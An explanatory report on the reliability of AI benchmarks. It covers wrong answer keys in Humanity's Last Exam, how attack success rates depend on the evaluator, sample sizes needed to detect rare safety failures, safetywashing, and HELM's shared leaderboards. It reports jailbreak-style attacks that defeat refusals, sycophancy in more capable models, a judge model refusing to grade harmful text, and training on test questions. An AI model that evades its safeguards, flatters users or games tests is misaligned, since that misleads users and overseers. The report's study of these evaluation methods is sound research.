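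### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a useful test of quality control because its creators put unusual effort into it. They offered $500,000 in prizes for good questions and required a detailed solution with each one. They logged more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that leading models could not answer. About 13,000 of the questions met that standard and went to reviewers with graduate degrees, who helped reduce them to the final set.

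Admitting only questions that models fail raises the share with wrong answer keys, because models also "fail" those questions. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key, and the models failed all of them. These 3,500 questions would then make up 27% of the 13,000 that reached the reviewers, who would have to remove most of the 3,500 to bring the share back to 5%.

The original reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam evidently missed many wrong answers. FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for science, combined human review with AI analysis and found that published research contradicted about 29% of the benchmark's chemistry and biology answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The Decoder adds that the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.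 FutureHouse published a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that had passed its checks.

The creators had already offered the public rewards for finding errors, in a search that ended in March 2025. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reports that they removed every error correctly flagged in that search and then finalized the benchmark at 2,500 questions. After FutureHouse's audit, they ran their own check and estimated an error rate of 18%. This is lower than 29% but still high for a benchmark whose 2026 paper describes each answer as "unambiguous and easily verifiable".

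A third group, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), reviewed the whole benchmark in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts checked each question and its answer, the team compared the answers with repeated attempts by several leading models, and its own experts made the final decisions. They kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. The revisions include fixes for missing assumptions and formatting errors, and "uncertain" often means that the team lacked the right specialist, so these counts don't show that three quarters of the answers were wrong.

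Their test results allow a rough estimate of how many questions have serious errors. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they would make up about a sixth to a third of the benchmark, which is consistent with both earlier figures. The estimate may be too high. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and they used models' answers as evidence when revising the answer key, which could have shifted the key towards answers that models tend to give.

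Errors on this scale affect absolute scores more than comparisons. If 20% of the answer key is wrong and no model matches the wrong answers, the highest possible score is 80%, and a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 8. Detecting that gap takes about a quarter more questions by the paired formula. The damage is greater when models approach the highest possible score, or when some models match the wrong answers more often than others.

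### Does popularity bring errors to light sooner?

Popular benchmarks are probably more likely to be checked. FutureHouse found the errors while testing its own research agent on the benchmark, and Truong and colleagues could use their method only because dozens of models had already answered the same questions. Outsiders have little reason to check a benchmark that only one developer uses, and Baack and colleagues found that most of the benchmarks in 2025 launch announcements were of this kind.

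Even popular benchmarks can go years without a thorough check. GSM8K came out in 2021, and Vendrow and colleagues published their revision of it in 2025. Truong and colleagues examined nine widely used benchmarks and knew of earlier systematic revisions for only two. Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, had its first outside audit within a year of its release.

These cases can't show whether errors last longer in little-used benchmarks. Finding out would require auditing a sample of them, but researchers mostly audit popular ones. Popular benchmarks may have more known errors only because more people have checked them.

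Finding errors does not guarantee that anyone will correct them. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the Stanford researchers, told Stanford HAI that benchmark developers' reactions had been "mixed" and that many were reluctant to commit to continuous improvement. Corrections also make scores harder to compare. Humanity's Last Exam now exists in an early version, a final version, FutureHouse's subset and Alibaba's revision, and scores on different versions are not directly comparable.

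## Are safety benchmarks used and checked less than capability benchmarks?

The main studies of safety benchmarks have no comparison group of capability benchmarks, so they do not show which kind is used or checked less. They found that many safety benchmarks are hard to run and that some creators don't know who uses their work. Safety results are also harder to compare, because a label such as "attack success rate" can refer to different measurements and because detecting rare failures requires very large samples.

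### How many safety benchmarks are there?

Two catalogues from 2026 each contain about 200 safety benchmarks, but they cover such a broad range that neither total shows how many test for dangerous behaviour in particular. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) lists 195 benchmarks released since 2018, but does not explain how they were found or selected. They include SimpleQA, which tests short factual answers, and a benchmark of financial intelligence. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks. It counts any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems as safety work, so its sample ranges from toxic language to fairness in medical AI.

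Solanke puts only seven of the 195 benchmarks in the catalogue (4%) in a "Popular" tier, the part of its complexity scale for benchmarks that are community standards or have many citations. In the 2025 launch announcements, about 7% of benchmarks were used by at least six of the 11 developers. The definitions differ, but in both groups only a small minority of benchmarks is widely used. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, is one widely used safety benchmark, with more than 2,600 citations.

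The catalogue also classes 137 code repositories as stale, but does not state how long a repository must go unchanged to count as stale. A lack of changes is not necessarily a problem, since a benchmark is supposed to stay fixed, but the code can stop working when software it depends on changes.

The number of new benchmarks in the catalogue peaked at 57 in 2023, fell by 18% in 2024 and fell more steeply in 2025. Solanke suggests that researchers are moving from building benchmarks to refining them. The fall could also arise because the catalogue missed recent benchmarks, which have fewer citations and are easier to overlook. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) searched academic databases systematically and found 11 safety benchmarks from 2023 and 19 from the first ten months of 2024, although only three of the 19 appeared after June. Their search covered three topics: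 jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules), prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) and hallucination (false statements presented as fact). Their counts cast doubt on the 2024 fall, but the search ended in November 2024, so it can't test the 2025 fall.

### Does the code run, and does anyone use it?

Chu and colleagues tried to run the code of all 31 benchmarks they found. Two researchers followed each repository's instructions on a dedicated server and gave up if they could not get the code working within four hours. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

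| Outcome | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Ran without changes | 12 |
| Ran after the researchers fixed something | 9 |
| Did not run within four hours | 3 |
| Repository held only data or other materials | 3 |
| No public repository | 4 |

The study's headline figure of 39% is the share of all 31 benchmarks that ran without changes (12), though Chu and colleagues call it a share of repositories. Among the 27 benchmarks with a repository, the share is 44%. The most common faults were mismatched software versions and file paths that did not exist. Users may fix such faults in different ways, and their scores may then come from slightly different tests under the same name.

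No central record shows who runs a benchmark, so the study used citations per day as a proxy for use. These correlated strongly (0.71) with the h-index of a benchmark's most prominent author, a measure of how many widely cited papers that person has written. Benchmarks with working code had more citations than those without accessible code. Automated ratings of code quality did not correlate significantly with citations, but with only 27 repositories, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more and may have missed a moderate one.

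Chu and colleagues also compared the benchmark papers with 382 other papers on the same three topics. They found that 87% of the benchmark papers had public code, compared with 44% of the others. The benchmark papers had more GitHub stars, but citation rates did not differ significantly, so safety benchmarks seem to get about as much academic attention as other safety research. This comparison does not show whether they get less attention than capability benchmarks.

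Citations also don't show whether anyone uses a benchmark to make decisions. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, four of whom worked in industry. The developers often did not know whether anyone had adopted their benchmarks. One, who had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, said, "We didn't really know how our benchmark was being used."

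The interviewees in industry said they did not use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. They relied on user logs, user feedback and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. One thought companies often publicise safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign. Li and colleagues recruited participants through their own networks and social media, and five interviews cannot show how common these practices are. Creators of capability benchmarks may know just as little about their users.

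The interviews also suggest why outsiders may find safety benchmarks harder to check. Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam could compare a chemistry answer with published research. But a participant who built a mental-health benchmark reported that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm, despite training sessions and several rounds of labelling. Another participant saw such disagreement as useful information about a subjective question. If that view is right, some items have no single correct label for an audit to confirm.

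### What do developers report, and who checks it?

Developers' safety reports often omit the numbers readers need to judge them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) presents a preliminary review of nine documents from leading developers, which found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

Even exact numbers can be ambiguous. In its model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card does not include the number of harmful responses among all 1,640. That number would be closer to what users experience, because each user receives a single response rather than an average over several.

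Readers can more easily check the precision of capability results because most capability reports use public benchmarks of known size. Anyone can estimate the standard error of a GPQA Diamond score from the score and the number of questions, 198, but they can't do this for an internal safety test if the company keeps its size private. Counting benchmarks in launch announcements would be an unfair way to compare safety and capability reporting, because developers often put safety results in system cards, which are separate documents about a model's tests and risks. Baack and colleagues left such documents out of their count.

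*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) compares developers' reports with those of outside evaluators on topics such as bias, sensitive content and environmental costs. Developers' reports contained far less detail on average, and reporting on bias, emissions and environmental costs had declined over time. Both groups covered sensitive content most consistently. The study covers only social impacts, so it does not show whether developers report capability results more thoroughly.

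Independent reporting is more common for safety than for capability. Developers were the only source for less than 1% of the safety results that Reuel and colleagues analysed, so there is less reason to worry about companies evaluating their own systems. But the interviews suggest that the share may be low partly because companies test safety internally and publish few scores on public benchmarks. An independently reported score is also still a single measurement unless someone repeats the test.

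### How can two attack success rates measure different things?

Solanke uses the term "metric collision" for different measurements that share a name. For example, three benchmarks in the catalogue report a safety score, but one checks whether a model keeps forbidden information secret, another gives equal weight to several aspects of safety for individual students, and a third gives different weights to different medical harms. A high refusal rate can be a good or a bad result, because some benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests and others penalise refusing harmless ones.

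An attack success rate is the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that an evaluator counts as successful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, show how much depends on the evaluator. They gave the 520 AdvBench requests to two older open models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and used an automated attack to try to prevent refusals. Eight automated evaluators then judged the same responses, and one of the researchers labelled them by hand. Two evaluators disagreed about which model was more vulnerable:

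| Evaluator | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |

The HarmBench classifier checks whether a response is an unambiguous example of what was requested. It missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 responses that the human had labelled as successful attacks, and most of those 16 were fake news, fake reviews or other misinformation. OpenAI's tool evaluates the response without the request. It flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the human had not labelled as successful attacks, and 32 of those were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons.

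If one paper tested Llama 2 with OpenAI's tool and another tested Llama 3 with the HarmBench classifier, the results would be 3.5% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, and a reader comparing them would conclude that Llama 3 was safer. If the papers had swapped evaluators, the results would be 4.4% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3, and Llama 2 would look safer. Testing more requests would not solve this, because the reversal comes from how each evaluator decides what counts as a success.

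This example is fairly extreme. Six of the eight evaluators scored the two models within one point of each other, and the gap on the HarmBench classifier was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A second attack, which disables refusals inside the model, was far more effective than the first on all eight evaluators. Large differences can therefore hold across evaluators even when small ones do not.

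Researchers often rely on other people's tools to define harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 did not define harmfulness and only five developed their own definition. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, are based on measurements that are not comparable.

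Some safety scores measure a company's filters more than its model. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both received a perfect 1.00 because moderation software blocked every attack prompt before it reached the model. The filter protects people who use the model through that service, but the score doesn't measure how the model would respond if a prompt got past the filter.

Even with a consistent scoring method for each benchmark, a single safety score can hide opposite tendencies. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 134 models on the same eight safety benchmarks. Models that did well on HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. The correlations between OR-Bench-Hard and two tests of harmful requests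 ranged from −0.67 to −0.77. A model that refused everything would do well on HarmBench and fail OR-Bench-Hard, so the average of its two scores would be a poor measure of its behaviour.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three underlying factors explained 77% of the differences between models, while a single factor explained only 47%. They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Contextual harm may partly reflect how the benchmarks score responses rather than what they measure, because it rests mainly on AdvBench and a health benchmark, the only two of the eight that score by searching for particular strings of text.

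### Why do rare failures need larger samples?

A model can pass every item on a safety benchmark and still fail often enough to matter. Suppose it fails on a share p of all possible test prompts. If the prompts are independent, the chance that it passes n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect result, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

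(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model has no failures on n prompts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Kaur calculates that a model with no failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts could still have a failure rate of up to 0.57%, or about one in 174.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 520 prompts | Chance of no failures in 2,100 prompts | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
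|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | Almost zero | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 12% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 81% | About 30,000 |

Benchmarks of ordinary size are therefore good at ruling out common failures. A perfect result on AdvBench is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1%, but a model with a rate of 0.1% would also get a perfect result more than half the time. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, too few to rule out a rate of 0.1% at the 95% level.

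Comparing two models takes even more data. If one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, an unpaired test needs about 4,670 prompts per model to detect the difference with 80% power. By the same formula, detecting a drop in error rate from 20% to 10%, as a capability benchmark might measure, takes only about 200 items per model. A paired test needs fewer prompts, but it would still need about 1,560 for the safety comparison even if the safer model failed only on prompts that the other also failed.

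Similar prompts make the problem worse, as related questions do on capability benchmarks. Many safety benchmarks build their prompts from a limited number of templates. Kaur gives an example with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between results within a template, which makes the variance 3.4 times as large. By that estimate, 520 prompts would be worth about 150 independent ones, and the upper bound after a perfect result would rise from about 0.6% to about 2%.

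Skilled red teaming can provide more evidence per trial than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team would succeed in 90% of its campaigns against an unsafe model and 10% of those against a safe one. A failed campaign would then be nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts for equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and a team would have to measure its real success rates on models already known to be safe or unsafe. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it uses, because each prompt builds on the last.

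The bound applies only to prompts like those in the benchmark. To estimate how often a model fails in use, Yu and colleagues multiply its failure rate in each category by how often real users send such requests. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests on one benchmark and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, but requests for sexual content were more than 100 times as common as self-harm requests in a collection of real conversations. The model would therefore comply with a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and with a request for sexual content about once in 110. Their published table gives a lower figure for sexual content, which does not match the formula. The estimate assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as the benchmark's.

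The formula leaves out how serious each failure is, and so do most benchmarks. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, and only 36 distinguished between levels of harm. The most serious failures may also be among the rarest, which would make a small benchmark more likely to miss them.

### Do safety scores track general capability?

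A safety benchmark can have enough items and a clear scoring rule, yet mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this on 26 chat models. They combined each model's results on 12 capability benchmarks into a single capability score, choosing the weights that captured as much of the variation between models as possible. Then they calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with higher safety scores always meaning safer behaviour:

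| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation quality | 0.79 |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Avoiding social stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

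The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA were no more distinct from capability than capability benchmarks were from each other. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present general improvements in capability as progress on safety. On the tests with negative correlations, more capable models tended to behave worse, including by telling users what they wanted to hear.

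The choice of metric can determine the result. Two common measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had correlations with accuracy of 0.96 and 0.20 on the same questions. The first, the Brier score, improves when a model answers more questions correctly as well as when its confidence is better calibrated. It is suitable for comparing ways of calibrating one model, but differences in score between models mostly reflect their accuracy.

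A safety benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, since more capable models may be more truthful, but a better score on it is weak evidence of any special work on safety. Some of the tests Ren and colleagues examined were also unusual choices for safety benchmarks. For instance, they included GPQA because researchers use its difficult questions to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

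Later studies of AI agents found a weaker or less consistent link between safety and capability. On *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents tend towards dangerous actions, safety correlated at only about 0.10 with models' Chatbot Arena ratings. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four agent-safety benchmarks. In one of these, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. Accuracy averaged over the safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, but the share of safe records correctly recognised correlated at only 0.16.

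Another flaw of R-Judge's official metric, the F1 score, is that it gives no direct credit for recognising safe records. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results.

Wang and colleagues also show that a false pattern can easily appear when few models are compared. Among seven models, those that were better at recognising safe records on R-Judge seemed more likely to carry out harmful tasks on AgentHarm, another of the four benchmarks. The correlation between the two safety scores was −0.64, but it was 0.02 when 18 models were included. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

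## What have HELM and other shared evaluation efforts achieved?

In 2022, researchers at Stanford University tested 30 language models on nearly all of the same 16 core tests, with the same prompts. Their project, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), later published many more leaderboards, but it stopped taking new results in June 2026. Several other organisations still run shared sets of tests, and the Every Eval Ever repository collects existing results so that researchers don't have to pay to run the same test twice.

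### How HELM tested its models

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) first lists the uses and qualities of language models that people might care about, then selects a subset that is feasible to test. Each use, called a scenario, combines a task, a subject area and a language (for example, summarising news articles in English). The 16 core scenarios mostly rely on existing benchmarks, including MMLU. Another 26 examine narrower topics, such as reasoning and disinformation. Of the 42 scenarios, 21 were new to mainstream evaluations of language models.

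Testing a model on a core scenario takes five steps:

1. The harness puts each item into a simple template, together with up to five solved examples.
2. It sends the same text to every model and repeats the test with three different sets of solved examples.
3. It scores the answers for accuracy and, where possible, for calibration, bias, toxicity and efficiency.
4. It sends altered versions of the items, for instance with typing errors or in another dialect, and checks how far accuracy falls. These results give the scores for robustness and fairness.
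5. The team publishes every prompt and every response.

HELM has seven kinds of measurement, including accuracy, and Liang and colleagues covered 98 of the 112 possible combinations of measurement and core scenario. The measurements beyond accuracy sometimes revealed large weaknesses. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, had the third-highest accuracy on a set of questions about stories, at 72.6%, but small changes to the text reduced its accuracy to 38.9%.

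Publishing the responses also lets anyone compare any two models with a paired test, which has more statistical power than an unpaired test, without paying for new answers.

HELM took 4,939 runs and 17.4 million queries to cover most of the 1,260 possible pairs of a model and a scenario. The commercial models cost $38,001 to run, and the open models took about 19,500 GPU hours. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard later cost about $40,000 and covered only 81 pairs. Agents work through many steps on each task, so testing 30 of them on 42 benchmarks would cost far more than HELM did.

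### From 17.9% to 96.0% of core scenarios

Before HELM, the average model had published results on 17.9% of the 16 core scenarios, or about three. HELM raised this to 96.0% across 30 models. The remaining results are missing because of technical problems with particular models.

To get the earlier figure of 17.9%, Liang and colleagues recorded which datasets researchers had used to test more than 40 language models. They counted a cell as filled if anyone had ever published a result for that model on that scenario, regardless of how the model was tested. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a story, they counted results from models trained on the task as well as from models that were only given a prompt. The share of cells with comparable scores must therefore have been lower.

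In another way, the figure makes the earlier situation look worse than it was. The HELM team chose the 16 scenarios, and several had no earlier results for any of the models. A list of the most popular benchmarks of the time would have given a higher starting figure. For some of the models, including Cohere's xlarge and Yandex's YaLM, the team found no public results.

The best-known example of missing overlap is Google's T5 and Anthropic-LM v4-s3, an early Anthropic model, whose original papers had no datasets in common. If each model had been tested on a random set of core scenarios, the overlap formula from earlier gives an average of about half a shared scenario per pair of models before HELM and almost 15 afterwards.

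### HELM Lite and the mean win rate

The first version of HELM was too demanding to repeat for every new model. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) introduced a cheaper successor a year later. It used one set of solved examples instead of three and left out the altered items, because robustness and fairness had correlated well with accuracy. It dropped calibration because many newer models no longer revealed the probabilities behind their answers. It also dropped an information-retrieval test that was very expensive to run. These cuts made room for tests in medicine, law and translation.

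HELM Lite used at most 1,000 items per scenario. For two models like Cedar and Rowan, a paired test on 1,000 items can detect a difference of about 3.4 points, so a single scenario could separate clearly different models but not models with similar accuracy. HELM Lite also included only five of MMLU's 57 subjects, so its MMLU scores aren't comparable with scores on the full benchmark.

HELM Lite ranks models by their mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats in each scenario, averaged over all scenarios. Liang and colleagues chose this measure because the scenarios use different kinds of score, which are hard to average meaningfully. They acknowledge that the result depends on which models are in the table.

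If there are M models and no ties, the mean win rate is another way of writing the average rank:

mean win rate = (M − average rank) / (M − 1)

It therefore has the weakness that Zhang and Hardt described. In the earlier example, A leads B by 0.6 to 0.4. If a third model is added that always loses to B but beats A on two tasks, A stays at 0.6 while B rises to 0.7 and moves into first place.

A developer could exploit this on a leaderboard that accepts submissions. A smaller version of B would probably have the same strengths as B but score lower, so it could easily serve as the third model. Stanford chose the models on HELM, which made such tactics harder. Later HELM leaderboards, including those for safety and Arabic, rank models by average score instead, so adding a model does not change the order of the others.

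### What happened to HELM's leaderboards?

Stanford built further suites with the same software. The dates of the last releases come from systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, a wiki article:

| Suite | First release | Last leaderboard release | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Classic (the original) | November 2022 | November 2023 | 42 scenarios |
| HELM Lite | December 2023 | January 2025 | General abilities, with up to 1,000 items per scenario |
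| HELM Safety | November 2024 | November 2025 | Five safety benchmarks |
| HELM Capabilities | March 2025 | November 2025 | Five harder benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA |

Stanford replaced its general suite after 13 months and again 15 months later. For HELM Capabilities, the team picked recent benchmarks that were difficult, widely used and not yet saturated. Replacing ageing tests keeps a leaderboard useful, but a model from 2022 and one from 2025 may both have HELM scores without having been tested on any of the same scenarios.

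HELM's leaderboards grew steadily while they were active. Three updates in 2024 added six, three and ten models to its separate MMLU leaderboard, according to the software's release notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of helm*. By June 2025, a Stanford study of how to shorten such tests could use responses from 183 models to more than 78,000 questions from five HELM leaderboards, according to Stanford CRFM, the centre that runs HELM.

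HELM's leaderboards no longer receive new models or evaluations under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, which took effect on 1 June 2026. The code and old results stay online, and volunteers fix serious faults when they have time. Volunteers may still add well-known models to the software so that other people can test them. The policy warns that parts of HELM may stop working as companies retire models or change their APIs.

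A leaderboard that stops adding new models soon stops showing which models are best. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023. No later model has led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's ten highest-ranked models in autumn 2026 all came out between March and September of that year, so none of them can be on HELM Capabilities.

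### One team's choices affect every comparison

When one team tests every model in the same way, differences between harnesses can't explain a gap in scores, but the shared method may still suit some models better than others. HELM Lite placed GPT-4 Turbo below the older GPT-4 because it was worse at following the required answer format. Liang and colleagues defend this penalty, arguing that programs that use a model's output need it in the right format. The format would matter less to someone reading the answers in a chat window.

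Error from a shared prompt style does not average out across scenarios. When separate teams each test a model with their own prompts, some prompts will help it and others will hurt it, but when one team uses the same style throughout, a model that handles that style badly loses points in every scenario. Adding items or scenarios then gives a more precise estimate of performance with HELM's prompts, which may differ from performance with better ones. HELM Lite's scores were sometimes lower than developers' own figures. Developers do use tailored prompts and more elaborate methods, but the HELM team could not tell how much of the difference this explained, because developers often keep their exact prompts private.

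Choices of this sort also affected the safety leaderboard. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, ran 24 models on the same five safety benchmarks. They wanted to fill a gap in coverage: an earlier survey had found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and researchers had used only 12 to test leading models by March 2024. For one of the five benchmarks, HarmBench, the leaderboard uses the plain harmful requests. In a separate test of nine models, the team used a version of HarmBench with added strings of text that are designed to defeat refusals. Scores fell by about 26% on average, and the order changed:

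| Model | Plain requests | Requests with added text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.981 | 0.879 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.913 | 0.625 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.898 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.849 | 0.765 |

GPT-4 Turbo beat GPT-4o mini on the plain requests but clearly lost to it on the others. The same team produced both results with the same scoring method, so the reversal reflects the choice of requests.

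The team also had to choose which models would act as judges. It considered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the best overall safety score, but that model graded only 72.8% of one weak model's HarmBench responses, mostly because it refused to assess harmful text. Dropping the ungraded responses would have removed many of the worst ones. Kaiyom and colleagues instead averaged the scores of two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which could grade nearly every response. Both judges were also among the 24 models under test, so any tendency to favour their own style of answer would affect the ranking.

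The shared set-up also did not make small benchmarks larger. SimpleSafetyTests, another of the five, has only 100 prompts. By the rule of three, a model that fails none of them could still fail on up to about 3% of similar prompts.

Because the prompts are public, developers can also train on them, deliberately or by accident. The HELM team wrote in 2022 that it had only a limited understanding of how many models had seen the test questions. It later began to encrypt its stored copy of GPQA, presumably to keep the questions out of training data. Private questions are harder to train on, but outsiders can't check them for errors. Many of the faults described earlier were discovered only because the questions were public.

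### Who pays for shared tests?

Companies that make AI models cover part of the cost of shared evaluations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and AI21 gave the HELM Lite team free credits to run their models, and the hosting company Together AI did the same for open models. Some support of this kind is hard to avoid, because the owner of a closed model controls access to it and sets the price.

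HELM's later leaderboards also relied on partners. The site 4o4-ai reports that Stanford produced a leaderboard for long documents with the luxury-goods group LVMH, using funding from a university programme for industrial partners. *HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025) presents a leaderboard made with the company Arabic.AI, whose model LLM-X came first overall and on six of the seven benchmarks. The team switched off extended reasoning where possible and left out models that always use it, so some strong competitors may be missing.

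This result may well be correct. A company that specialises in Arabic has good reason to build a strong Arabic model, and every response is open to inspection. But readers have to check the responses themselves, and a single bug in a shared leaderboard can affect the scores of many models at once.

### Other shared leaderboards

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard covered far more models than HELM with far fewer tests. Its second version ranked 4,576 models on six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, which had replaced the easier MMLU. Hugging Face ran the tests, but only on openly available models, so readers could not use the leaderboard to compare them with closed ones such as GPT-4. Liang and colleagues wrote that the leaderboard's simplicity had inspired HELM Lite. Hugging Face has since shut down the leaderboard.

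Stanford originally planned to cover safety through a joint benchmark with MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for tests of computing speed. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024) describes an early version, which covered only an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant and had tests for seven of 13 categories of hazard. At the end of that year, Stanford and MLCommons instead released separate safety benchmarks, HELM Safety and AILuminate, within a month of each other.

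AILuminate gives widely used models a safety grade, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). Peter Mattson, the founder of MLCommons, said companies had no standard way to evaluate the safety of products built on AI. One advantage of grades over precise scores is that they don't encourage companies choosing a product to compare models whose scores differ only by chance. But two nearly identical models can still get different grades if they fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

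Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis run their own tests, and each combines several benchmarks into an index. Epoch AI's *Models* page listed 390 models in autumn 2026, about 13 times as many as the first HELM study. Users can filter the list by benchmark coverage, which differs between models. When a benchmark becomes saturated, the operator of an index can add a harder one without starting a new leaderboard, but readers have to trust its choice of benchmarks and its method of combining them. The top ten models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and readers can't tell from the index alone which kinds of task those companies lead on.

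### Sharing results instead of rerunning tests

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common format used by the repository from which Reuel and colleagues took their data. About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the format, and Yifan Mai, who publishes HELM's software releases, contributed to the project.

Each run gets one record. For Larch's score on GPQA Diamond, the record would have five parts:

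- the source of the result, including whether Larch's developer or an outsider ran the test
- the model's name, and the hosting service or software that ran it
- settings such as temperature and maximum reply length
- the score of 75.8%, with its possible range and a note that higher is better
- optionally, a file with Larch's answers to all 198 questions

Few people would fill in such a form by hand for thousands of results, so Batzner and colleagues wrote converters that translate the output of three common harnesses: HELM, EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect AI. Contributors have written other converters for particular leaderboards. A program checks each new record for missing fields and wrong data types. If two sources disagree, the repository keeps both results, such as LLaMA 65B's two conflicting MMLU scores.

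A precise description of each score matters because a single name can cover different calculations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better:

perplexity = e^(total prediction error / N)

Some programs calculate perplexity per word and others per token. For the same predictions, Llama 2 7B has a perplexity of 8.8 per word and 5.5 per token. An older model, OPT-6.7B, has 12.3 per word and 10.9 per token. Llama 2 is therefore 3.5 points better per word, but a reader who unknowingly compared its per-word figure with OPT's per-token figure would see a lead of only 2.1 points.

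By May 2026 the repository held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, drawn from 31 formats. Reuel and colleagues counted only 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks in data from the same repository, probably because they merged different names for the same thing and used a different snapshot. Using the larger counts, a table of every model against every benchmark would have about 50 million cells, with only around 0.4% filled. Collecting results makes it easier to find models that were tested on the same benchmarks, but it doesn't supply scores for tests that nobody has run. Five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems in the collection.

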